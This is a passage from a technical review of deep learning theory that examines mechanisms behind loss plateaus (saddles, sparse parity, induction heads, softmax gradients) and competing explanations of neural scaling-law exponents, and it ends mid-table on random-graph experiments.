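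Inoue and colleagues also removed the plateau by using natural gradient descent at low learning rates. This method adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the network's output. It would also remove the plateau from the two-layer linear network, because the product u would then approach s directly. So we can't tell from this result which mechanism caused the plateau.

In both models, the network lingers near a saddle. Several mechanisms fit the description "the network was stuck at a saddle", so a more precise explanation has to specify which direction leads out and why the network moves slowly along it. Theorists are now studying saddles in more realistic networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) is about the escape from the first saddle, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) and *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer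 Perceptrons* (2026) continue this work. For transformers, Gopalani and Hu object that existing saddle-to-saddle results need strong assumptions, such as a restricted form of attention and initial weights close to zero.

### Hidden progress on parity

On some tasks, a partly correct solution gives almost no reduction in error. In a sparse parity problem, each input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to find which k values matter. If it uses the wrong set, even one that differs from the right set by a single value, its outputs are uncorrelated with the labels. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and only one reduces the error.

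Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this problem, including a simplified transformer. Most plateaued for a long time, then suddenly succeeded. One obvious explanation is that gradient descent searches at random until it finds the right set.

Barak and colleagues compared this explanation with their results. A random search is most likely to have its first success on the first attempt, and less likely to have it on each later one, so some runs should finish very early, but none of a million runs did. The random order of the data should also affect how long training takes, but runs that shared initial weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Finally, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n that depends on k, while a blind search through possible weights would take exponentially long in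 n.

In Barak and colleagues' explanation, the gradient on the relevant inputs is slightly larger from the beginning, and training slowly amplifies this difference. A simplified case shows why the error stays flat. Suppose the network multiplies three sums, each covering its own group of inputs, and each group contains one relevant input. If the weight on each relevant input is 0.1, the output's correlation with the label is 0.1³, or 0.001. Doubling all three weights raises the correlation only to 0.008. When the weights reach 0.5, the correlation is 0.125, and it climbs quickly from there. Barak and colleagues prove that an idealized network of this kind has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of the training time before it succeeds, compared with 50% for guessing.

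At a coarse level, the parity network resembles the three-layer linear network, because the gradient on each weight contains the product of the others. But the parity network must also pick out the relevant inputs, so adding irrelevant ones lengthens the plateau. The linear network makes "hidden progress" too, since its product u grew 400-fold while the loss stayed flat. Hidden progress is therefore more a feature that any of these mechanisms can have than a separate mechanism.

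The task alone doesn't guarantee a plateau. In two of the group's wider networks with polynomial activation functions, the error fell in a roughly straight line from the start.

### Induction heads

A transformer's attention consists of separate units called heads, each of which selects earlier positions to draw information from. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the head predicts C.

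*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which is itself of little use without the induction head. The previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds the information "preceded by B". When the text reaches the second B, the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies C to the output.

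Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form at about the same time as an abrupt improvement in language models' ability to use their context. They ruled out some outside causes, since the improvement didn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay and also appeared when they trained some small models on different text. Afterward, the models got worse at predicting a token when the text departed from an earlier sequence, as one would expect if they now relied on copying.

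This evidence connects induction heads with the drop but doesn't explain the plateau before it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the plateau using clamping, which sets part of the network's activity to the ideal values throughout training, so the rest of the network learns as if that part were already finished.

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer without the usual feed-forward layers. Each example showed two images of handwritten characters, each with a randomly chosen label, and then a new image of one of the two characters. The transformer had to give the matching label. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time because it had learned only to choose between the two labels it had just seen. Then accuracy climbed to 99.99%.

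Singh and colleagues first made a toy model with three vectors whose product has to match a target. It plateaus for the same reason as the linear network. Supplying one vector shortened the wait, and supplying two removed it. They then looked for the same pattern in the transformer:

| Supplied throughout training | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
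| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the previous-token head does | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Everything except copying | Smooth exponential |

They conclude that three interacting parts cause the plateau: the previous-token head, the matching of the new image to an earlier one, and the copying of the label. They chose three vectors for the toy model because they had found three parts, so the number three wasn't a risky prediction. But the smooth curves are good evidence that interaction causes the delay in this transformer. If matching and copying were each slow to start on their own, the plateau would have remained.

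When Singh and colleagues trained on more kinds of character or more labels, the drop in loss came later. By clamping all but one part, they found that extra characters slowed matching but not copying, while extra labels slowed copying but not matching. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might similarly delay induction heads in a language model, because it makes copying harder.

In their removal tests, switching off any one head in the second layer of the trained network barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy was around 98% without the strongest head, and also with only that head switched on. The heads were redundant, so someone who removed them one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

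Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyze the same circuit mathematically. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and they observe that only three of these dimensions account for the induction head. The time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. The shared number is weak evidence that these three dimensions correspond to Singh and colleagues' three parts. A better test would be to supply each part in turn and check whether the corresponding dimension stops contributing to the plateau.

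### Weak gradients through the softmax

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, trace some plateaus to the softmax, which turns an attention head's score z for each position into the weight that position receives:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates attention on the highest-scoring positions, and a high one spreads it out. The effect of a position's score on its own weight is

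$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\tau}$$

If the right position has a weight of 0.5, this is 0.25/τ. At a weight of 0.01, it is only 0.0099/τ, about 25 times smaller. A head that attends mostly to the wrong positions therefore gets little gradient to correct it. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a higher learning rate can't fix this, because other parts of the gradient are already large.

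Their main task uses an image with two digits and two pictures of clothing. If the digits match, the network must classify the clothing at top right, and otherwise the clothing at bottom left. The network is graded only on the clothing. Transformers soon learned to classify one of the two pictures at random, which gives an accuracy of 40–55%, and then stalled for hundreds of epochs. With some random seeds, they still had not learned to compare the digits after 1,000 epochs. A ResNet, which has no attention, learned both steps immediately, so a two-step task alone does not produce the stall.

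The group then tried two changes to the softmax. One starts training at a low temperature and gradually raises it to the usual value. The other, which they found most effective, adjusts the temperature according to how much the scores vary. Both methods made transformers learn the comparison sooner and with more random seeds. In more natural settings, changing the softmax also improved in-context learning with handwritten characters and made the sudden drop in a language model's loss on Wikipedia text happen earlier.

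These tests show that the softmax temperature τ affects how long the plateau lasts, but they don't establish that weak softmax gradients are the reason. Each score is a product of two learned quantities, the query and the key, divided by τ. Lowering τ multiplies every score by the same factor, as larger initial query and key weights would. Lowering τ should therefore shorten the plateau even if the cause is the multiplication of small weights.

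### What small transformers do on the plateau

Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers and keep the remainder. They used raw attention scores instead of converting them into weights with a softmax, specifically to rule out weak softmax gradients as a cause of the plateau. The plateau still appeared, so the softmax isn't necessary for it on this task. The plateau was longer with softmax attention, which suggests that the softmax can add to the delay.

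The network also trained on new examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorize. On the plateau, it got the first answer right, which only requires copying the first number, but got most of the others wrong. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its answers matched the next one in the sequence. Its internal representations of different positions became nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they all point the same way).

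Early in training, the network used only a few distinct answers even in a task whose correct answers never repeat consecutively, so the repetition didn't simply come from the data. When every correct answer in a sequence was the same, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetitive answers therefore seem to be an easy first solution for this kind of network, though Gopalani and Hu don't know why.

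Meanwhile, the share of total attention on the positions needed for each answer rose from near zero to about 0.8 over training. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, had seen a similar change in a BERT language model trained to fill in missing entries of a matrix. The model copied its input during the plateau, and its attention followed recognizable patterns only after the loss dropped.

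To test whether attention controlled the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu scaled its strength at the correct positions. Multiplying it by ten from the start of training made the loss drop earlier and reduced the repetition, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 delayed the drop. They then took parts from a trained network, froze them and trained the rest from random weights. There was no significant plateau when the frozen parts were the embeddings and attention pattern, but the plateau remained when they were the feed-forward layers, or the embeddings and output layer.

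The delay in this network therefore comes mainly from learning where to attend. The network had no softmax, so softmax can't be the cause, even though blaming it would predict the same result. The number of multiplied layers doesn't explain the delay either, because the plateau disappeared when the attention pattern was supplied, even though several layers still had to learn together. Gopalani and Hu say it is still an open question why attention is slow to learn on these tasks.

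### Tests for each account

The accounts differ most clearly when someone changes the starting weights, the data or the temperature, or supplies a finished component:

| Cause of the wait | Smaller initial weights | More diverse data | Lower attention temperature | One component supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weights multiplied across layers | Longer, by a logarithm for two layers and a power law for three | Weaker patterns come later | Shorter, if attention scores start too small | No plateau with two layers, a shorter one with three |
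| Hidden units that stay alike | Longer, because differences between units also shrink | Longer if there are more distinct units to learn | No prediction | Plateau survives a correct output layer |
| Slow amplification on parity | Longer, if weights on relevant inputs shrink | Longer with more irrelevant inputs | No prediction | Shorter, if someone reveals a relevant input |
| Several attention components | Longer | More characters slow matching, more labels slow copying | Shorter, if matching is the slowest part | Shorter, and smooth once only one part has to learn |
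| Weak softmax gradients | Depends on where attention starts | No prediction | Shorter early in training, but can backfire later | Only ready-made attention removes the plateau |

The predictions about initial weight size have the strongest mathematical support but the weakest evidence from transformers. The formulas come from linear networks and from the student network that Saad and Solla analyzed. Testing them in a transformer is awkward because its normalization layers rescale the signals between layers, which can cancel much of the effect of changing the initial weights. An experimenter could instead shrink the initial query and key weights, which still affect attention, and check whether the plateau's length grows logarithmically or as a power law as those weights get smaller.

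Experimenters have tested the effects of data and supplied components in real transformers, but mostly in small ones trained on artificial tasks, which are also toy models by the broad definition. Deshpande and Narasimhan, cited by Hoffmann and colleagues, ran the closest test on ordinary text. They nudged BERT's attention towards preset patterns, and it trained faster. This agrees with the result of Gopalani and Hu's intervention, although faster training is a weaker result than removing a plateau.

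Gopalani and Hu only observed larger language models. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between representations rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Large models therefore go through the same collapse early in training, but whether slow attention causes it is unknown because nobody intervened. Supplying trained attention weights to a small Pythia model at the start of training would test this directly, and would take far less compute than training the largest models.

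Plateaus are also hard to see in a language model's overall loss, because it averages the losses on billions of tokens, many of which are easy to predict without the skill in question. Olsson and colleagues therefore examined individual tokens to see what had changed. In the linear network, a mode that accounts for half of the loss produces an obvious drop, but a thousand modes learned at slightly different times could produce a smooth curve, even though each mode's strength barely changed at first and then rose suddenly.

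## Power-law scaling explained by the structure of the data

Averaging over many separate gains can make a loss curve smooth, but that doesn't make it a power law. A power law also isn't evidence for any particular cause. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (2005) surveys unrelated processes that generate power laws, with examples including city sizes, earthquakes and solar flares. Even random typing produces one. On a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, each extra letter makes a given word 27 times rarer and the number of possible words 26 times larger, so word frequency falls roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.01. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers have also questioned how common genuine power laws are.

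Theorists have traced the power law in a network's loss to its training data in at least three ways: through the dimension of the data, the frequencies of the skills the data requires, and the spectrum of a kernel. Here α_N is the scaling exponent for model size and α_D is the exponent for dataset size. In the derivations, "loss" means the loss above its floor.

### Dividing up a surface

A photograph consists of thousands of numbers. But if every photograph shows the same face, which can only turn sideways and nod, two numbers are enough to describe each one. The photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible images, so their intrinsic dimension is 2. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network maps its data onto such a surface and uses extra parameters to cut the surface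 into smaller regions.

Suppose the surface has d dimensions and the number of regions, each of width s, is proportional to the number of parameters N. Then N grows as $s^{-d}$. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of flat pieces. Within one region, a flat piece misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to s², and squaring the error gives

$$L \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}$$

The same exponent holds for cross-entropy, which is also approximately quadratic near its minimum. If d is 8, halving the width of the regions takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and divides the loss by 16, so α_N is 0.5.

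In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to the amount of data. A network with more than enough parameters can fit D training examples exactly, so its error on a new input depends on the input's distance from the nearest training example. That distance shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, and by the same reasoning the loss should fall as $D^{-4/d}$. They prove only that the loss falls at least as fast as $D^{-1/d}$, but they expect an exponent of 4/d to be typical for piecewise linear networks. The exponents for data and parameters should then be equal.

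They also describe a regime in which the exponent doesn't depend on dimension. When a small network has far more data than parameters, the gap between its loss and the best it could reach falls as 1/D, where D is the size of the dataset. Experiments with several architectures and datasets gave exponents close to 1, as predicted. The prediction requires little more than smoothness, so it can't be used to choose between explanations of the smaller exponents that large networks show.

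### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a language model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a numbered list. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first.

Suppose each prediction depends on a single skill, and the k-th most common skill is the relevant one with probability proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. If having the skill always lowers the loss by the same amount, a network that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss of

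$$L \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so α_N = a.

Data works differently. Say a network has to see a skill used τ times before it can learn it. Among D examples, skill k comes up about $D\,p_k$ times, where $p_k$ is its probability. The rarest skill the network can learn is the one that comes up τ times, which gives

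$$n \propto D^{1/(1+a)}, \qquad L \propto D^{-a/(1+a)}$$

With a = 0.5, learning 100 times as many skills reduces the loss to a tenth. This requires 100 times as many parameters but 1,000 times as much data.

The power law in the skill frequencies is an assumption here. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) instead assumes that a network has to cross barriers between one solution and the next, and that the barrier heights follow an exponential distribution. If the waiting time at a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law.

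### Kernel regression

Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed set of features, and a linearized network is one example. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Mathematically, it splits into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and the regression needs fewer examples to learn a pattern with a larger eigenvalue. The function that the regression has to learn, the target, is a sum of the same patterns with coefficients $c_i$. After D examples without noise, the loss is roughly

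$$L(D) \approx \sum_i c_i^2\left(\frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda_i+\lambda_D}\right)^2$$

The fraction is close to 0 for patterns well before the D-th and close to 1 for patterns well after it, so the regression has learned roughly the first D patterns and missed the rest. If $c_i^2$ falls as $i^{-(1+r)}$, the missed patterns contribute a loss of about $D^{-r}$. Small errors in the learned patterns also add to the loss and can limit the exponent. If the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-b}$, α_D is the smaller of r and 2b.

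Bahri and colleagues analyze a target with random weights, for which the squared coefficients fall at the same rate as the eigenvalues. Both exponents then equal r. They also note that on a d-dimensional manifold, the eigenvalues of a kernel with t continuous derivatives fall at least as fast as $i^{-(1+t/d)}$. If the eigenvalues fall at exactly this rate, r = t/d, so the exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension. In such cases the kernel and manifold accounts describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

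### Equal in model size, unequal in data

Choosing d = 8, a = 0.5 and r = 0.5 gives three identical curves for model size. The curves for data are not all the same:

| Account | α_N | α_D | Loss left after 100 times more parameters | Loss left after 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, d = 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% |
| Skills, a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 10% | 10% |
| Kernel, r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% |

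Learning skills takes more data than learning the same number of patterns in kernel regression, because the network learns from each example only the skill that example uses, and most examples repeat skills it already has. In kernel regression, each example constrains the coefficients of all the patterns at once, so D examples are enough to learn roughly D patterns.

Measuring both exponents on one task should therefore separate the skills account from the other two, but the published measurements conflict. Michaud and colleagues found α_D below α_N, as their model requires, for most of the pairs of exponents they took from a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and others. Sharma and Kaplan, however, had reported that the data exponent was slightly larger in almost all cases in that paper and in a 2020 paper by Kaplan and others. For language models, Dębowski reports in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling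 through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) that Kaplan and others found a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for model size (0.076), while Jordan Hoffmann and others found the reverse in a 2022 paper. Michaud and colleagues call the evidence too messy to support or contradict their model, which seems fair.

For language, the comparison could hardly have distinguished the two accounts anyway. If α_N is 0.076, the skills account predicts an α_D of 0.076/1.076, or 0.071, and the manifold account predicts 0.076. That 7% difference is much smaller than the error from forgetting to subtract the floor, which changed the exponent for the Pythia models by nearly a factor of two. Image classification would be a better test, because researchers have measured exponents of about 0.5 there, which puts the two predictions for α_D as far apart as they are in the table.

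Networks can also miss the predicted exponents even on data designed to fit the skills account. Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 sparse parity problems, where the answer to each was the parity of its own set of three bits out of 100. The problems' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned each problem abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and training steps.

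The values of the exponents fit the predictions less well. The exponent for training steps was predicted to be 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but was 0.45. They attribute this to the network learning rare problems faster than expected, with the time to learn a problem growing as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$. That correction raises the prediction only to 0.4/(1.4 × 0.81), or 0.35, so most of the gap remains. When they varied a, the exponent for model size was below the prediction for small a and above it for large a. The data exponent was well above the prediction for small a, perhaps because they stopped each run at its lowest test loss, before the network had learned every problem it could. So a real network's exponents could disagree with a/(1+a) without refuting the skills account, and approximate agreement wouldn't strongly support it either.

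### Measuring the dimension

The manifold account has a quantity that researchers can measure without looking at the loss. Sharma and Kaplan estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activity in a trained network's last hidden layer from the distances between neighbouring points. For each point, take the distance to its second-nearest neighbour and divide it by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the share of points for which this ratio exceeds μ is

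$$\mu^{-d}$$

For half of the points on a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest. In eight dimensions, this is true of one point in 256.

In their cleanest tests, a small "teacher" network with random weights generated the data, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it. They controlled the dimension by varying the number of inputs the teacher responded to, from 2 to 19. The measured dimension was close to 4/α_N throughout. They then changed the loss from the square of the error to its p-th power. The theory implies an exponent of 2p/d for this loss, and the measured exponents matched it for a teacher with a dimension of about 7.

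The most telling experiment added the outputs of two teachers with separate inputs, one with a dimension of about 3 and the other with a dimension of about 5. A student can learn each part in its own section of the network, so the exponent should depend on the larger dimension, even though the measured dimension of the combined surface is the sum of the two. The results agreed with this prediction, which few other theories would make. The account did well on these control-parameter tests, which had definite numerical predictions, but only in small networks on artificial data.

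The evidence from real data is weaker. The exponent for a convolutional network trained on small photographs matched 4/d quite well, but the network was overfitting, which the theory does not cover. Bahri and colleagues found that the data exponent closely followed the predicted relation to dimension in teacher-student experiments, but they call the relationship on standard image datasets "less clear". They also found that merging the labels of 100 kinds of image into broader categories did not change the data exponent, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels, as one would expect if the network is mapping a surface on which the images lie. But the architecture also had an effect, since wider networks had larger exponents up to a point.

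For language, Sharma and Kaplan measured a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and found a dimension above 90, while the published exponent of 0.076 gives 4/α_N ≈ 53. They regard the two as compatible because 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent. A target with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension implies, as in the experiment with two teachers. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves only the prediction that the exponent will be at least 0.044, which almost any published value would satisfy.

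The mismatch may also be larger than it looks. The 0.076 comes from a pure power law with no floor, but the theory describes the loss above the floor. With an exponent of 0.34, as in fits that include a floor, 4/α_N is about 12. The measured dimension could be wrong too, because the method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions. But it usually underestimates the dimension there, so correcting the error would widen the gap. Within a single passage of text, the measured dimension was only about 7, so a single number may not describe the geometry of language.

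### Losses on single tokens

The skills account can be tested on individual tokens. In its simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill, so the loss on a token should stay high until the model is large enough to have that skill and then drop. At any given model size, the losses should form two clusters, a high one for tokens whose skill the model lacks and a low one for tokens whose skill it has.

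Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The losses did not form two clusters. Losses near zero were the most common, especially in larger models, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The loss fell abruptly at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes.

The group's explanation is that most tokens depend on several skills, much as many genes affect a person's height. This preserves the theory but makes it harder to test, because a token that can depend on any number of skills could show a sudden drop, a staircase or a smooth decline in its loss. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that with one training run per model size, some of the sudden drops could be noise.

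They also tried to measure the skill frequencies directly. If a model uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, the gradients of the two losses should point in similar directions. They therefore grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest Pythia model. Many of the groups made sense. In one, every token continued a numerical sequence. The scaling exponent of 0.083 they had measured for the Pythia models implies that group size should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of −1.083. The measured slope was about −1.24.

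The group estimates that this slope is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the value of a could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. This range includes both 0.083 and the 0.34 from fits with a floor. On the parity problems, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. The estimate of a is compatible with the skills account, but many other values would have been too.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

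Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) take the step missing from these tests in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure two properties of a text, calculate from them how fast a language model's loss should fall with more data, and compare the prediction with results from trained networks. Simon and colleagues had listed predicting scaling laws among the important open problems for a theory of deep learning.

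One of the two properties is how much context helps. Let $H_n$ be the uncertainty about the next token for a perfect predictor that can see the previous n tokens. It falls towards a floor $H_\infty$ as n grows:

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens, such as "thunder" and "rain", one can measure how often the second appears $n$ places after the first and subtract the frequency expected by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting table, which measures its strongest correlation, falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

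A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from chance fluctuations in the training text. In a text of D tokens, these fluctuations are proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$. Correlations at distance n are therefore detectable if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than some multiple of $D^{-1/2}$, which sets a horizon:

$$n^*(D) \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Tokens further back than this are useless to the model until it gets more data. If the model makes good use of everything within its horizon, its loss is close to that of a perfect predictor that sees only the last n* tokens. Substituting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives

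$$L(D) - H_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

so α_D = γ/(2β). With the values for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, ten times as much text makes the horizon about 3.7 times longer and removes about 35% of the loss above the floor.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers that they trained from scratch:

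| Text | γ | β | Predicted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The measured loss curves had slopes close to these values. The 95% confidence intervals for the fitted exponents overlapped the predicted range for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and to all 8 points on WikiText.

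The theory also makes a prediction about the loss at each context length $n$. As the amount of data grows, the loss with ten tokens of context falls differently from the loss with a hundred, but the curves should coincide when the amount of data is divided by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss is multiplied by $n^\gamma$. They approximately did, and the match became visibly worse when the group replaced the measured β with values outside its margin of error. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an α_D of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still agreed with 0.185, and the group does not explain the discrepancy.

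They also checked the intermediate step, that a model quickly learns to use what lies within its horizon. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, once the model had at least ten times the data needed to detect the correlations, the loss approached its floor faster than the overall loss did, as the theory requires.

This is much stronger evidence than a fitted curve. If an unrelated mechanism were equally likely to produce any exponent from 0.05 to 0.5, the exponent would fall in the predicted range for TinyStories about 6% of the time and in the wider range for WikiText about 11% of the time. If the two results were independent, both would fall in range about once in 150 attempts. The manifold account could reproduce the same two slopes with dimensions of about 22 and 28, and the skills account with a = 0.23 and 0.16, but their supporters would be choosing those values after seeing the slopes. To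 provide comparable evidence, they would have to measure the dimension or the skill frequencies before seeing the slopes.

"No free parameters" means that nobody adjusted γ or β to fit the scaling curve, but measuring them involved some judgment. In WikiText, the correlations fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another beyond it. The group used the first rate because the horizons in their experiments fell within that range. They estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, since nobody can count every possible context. This is less circular than it sounds, because they measured how the loss depends on context length in a model trained on the most data, not how it depends on the amount of data, and models of quite different designs gave consistent values.

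The theory also covers only the case in which data is the bottleneck, so it gives no exponent for model size or compute. It predicts the slope of the curve but not its height. The horizons in the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of more than 100,000. Whether γ and β stay constant over such distances is unknown, and the break in WikiText's correlations is a reason to doubt it. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which can't learn quickly enough within the horizon. If so, the exponent depends on the text only for networks that can.

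Nobody has yet tried to change the exponent by changing natural text. One way would be to shuffle the order of the sentences in WikiText, which would destroy most correlations between sentences but preserve those within them. On the horizon account, the improvement from extra data should then tail off sooner, once the horizon reaches the length of a typical sentence. If the exponent instead comes from the frequencies of skills that mostly operate within a sentence, shuffling should make little difference.

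### From word frequencies to scaling

Dębowski asks whether the scaling law could follow from the frequencies of words. The argument links four power laws. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $k^{-z}$, with z close to 1 (the proof needs z to be greater than 1). If the words are drawn independently, this implies Heaps' law, by which a text of t words contains about $t^h$ different ones, where h = 1/z. With z = 1.25, for example, h is 0.8, and a text ten times as long has about 6.3 times as many different words.

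Hilberg's hypothesis is a similar claim about information. Under it, the total uncertainty of a text of t words is a constant amount per word plus an extra part that grows as $t^h$. Each new word therefore adds the constant amount, which is the floor on a model's loss, plus an extra amount proportional to $t^{h-1}$. A model trained on D words can't predict the next word with less uncertainty than this, so its loss above the floor falls no faster than $D^{-(1-h)}$.

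The step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis needs the most justification. For this step, Dębowski uses a toy source of text, the Santa Fe process, in which each token consists of a fact's number and a bit that gives its truth value. A reader can't predict the bit when a fact first appears, but can always predict it afterwards, so new uncertainty enters the text exactly as fast as new facts do. The process closely resembles the skills model with a threshold of one example, and it gives the same pair of exponents, since 1 − 1/z equals a/(1+a) when z = 1 + a.

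Each step of the argument has its own assumptions. Words in real text come in bursts, so they are not independent draws, and for dependent words the proof gives only a weaker lower bound on vocabulary growth. The step from vocabulary to information assumes that the text splits into references and facts, that the facts are independent of the order in which the text mentions them, and that each fact adds at least a fixed amount of new information. Dębowski presents this as an abstraction, not as a realistic model of how people write. The last step holds for a wide range of sources, but it only limits how steep the scaling curve can be and doesn't show that any network reaches that limit.

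An estimate of h = 0.8 from compressing large collections of text gives upper limits of 0.2 for α_D and (1 − h)/h = 0.25 for α_N. The exponents that Kaplan and others reported are well below both limits. The predicted data exponents for WikiText (0.141) and TinyStories (0.185) are also below 0.2, though TinyStories is close to it. A model-size exponent of 0.34 would exceed the limit of 0.25. That may not be a fatal problem, because an h of 0.74 would allow it, and Dębowski points out that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much information a network can store.

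Comparing the two theories on the same text shows what measuring correlations adds. Hilberg's hypothesis implies that γ = 1 − h, so γ is the steepest data exponent that Dębowski's argument allows. For TinyStories, that would be 0.325 if the uncertainty kept falling at the same rate over the whole training text. The transformers' exponent was only about 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory can account for the shortfall, because in it a network has to find distant correlations amid the noise before it can use them, while an ideal predictor's performance doesn't suffer from that search.

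The derivation from word frequencies also leaves open why those frequencies follow Zipf's law. Linguists have many competing explanations, including random typing. Power-law scaling may not require a power law in the data, since networks have shown it on data without one, and superposition is another possible explanation for the scaling.

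## Power-law scaling without power laws in the data

Theories that trace the scaling exponent to word frequencies, skills or correlations between words all start from a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers on data without a power law, and the loss still followed a power law.

### Random walks on a random graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some of them. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of nodes has the same chance of sharing an edge. The graph in the main experiment had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so a typical node had about 13 neighbours. A random walk starts at a node and repeatedly moves to a neighbour, with each neighbour equally likely. The group treated each node as a token and each walk of 50 nodes as a short text, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next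 node.

In English, a few words are extremely common and most are rare. On this graph, nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, so no node appears much more often than the rest. The correlation between two positions in a walk also decays exponentially with the distance between them, not as a power law.

Even so, the loss above its floor fell roughly as a power of both model size and data. The average exponent was 1.03 for parameters (α_N) and 0.75 for data (α_D). Compared with the best exponential curve of the form $a + be^{-cx}$, the power law had, on average, about 7 times smaller squared error for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

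An exponential is a sensible alternative to a power law for the data curve. A learner with equal neighbour probabilities built in would only need to find out which edges exist. If the graph has M edges, each step crosses a given edge in a given direction with probability 1/(2M), so the chance that this crossing has not appeared after D steps is about $e^{-D/(2M)}$. The transformers evidently did not learn this way. However, many curves that are not power laws also fall more slowly than an exponential, so this comparison is a weak test. On a larger graph, the power law's advantage over the exponential shrank to about 3 times for parameters and 8 times for data.

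The exponents also depended heavily on the graph:

| Graph | Power law in the data | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges | None | 0.67 | 0.68 |
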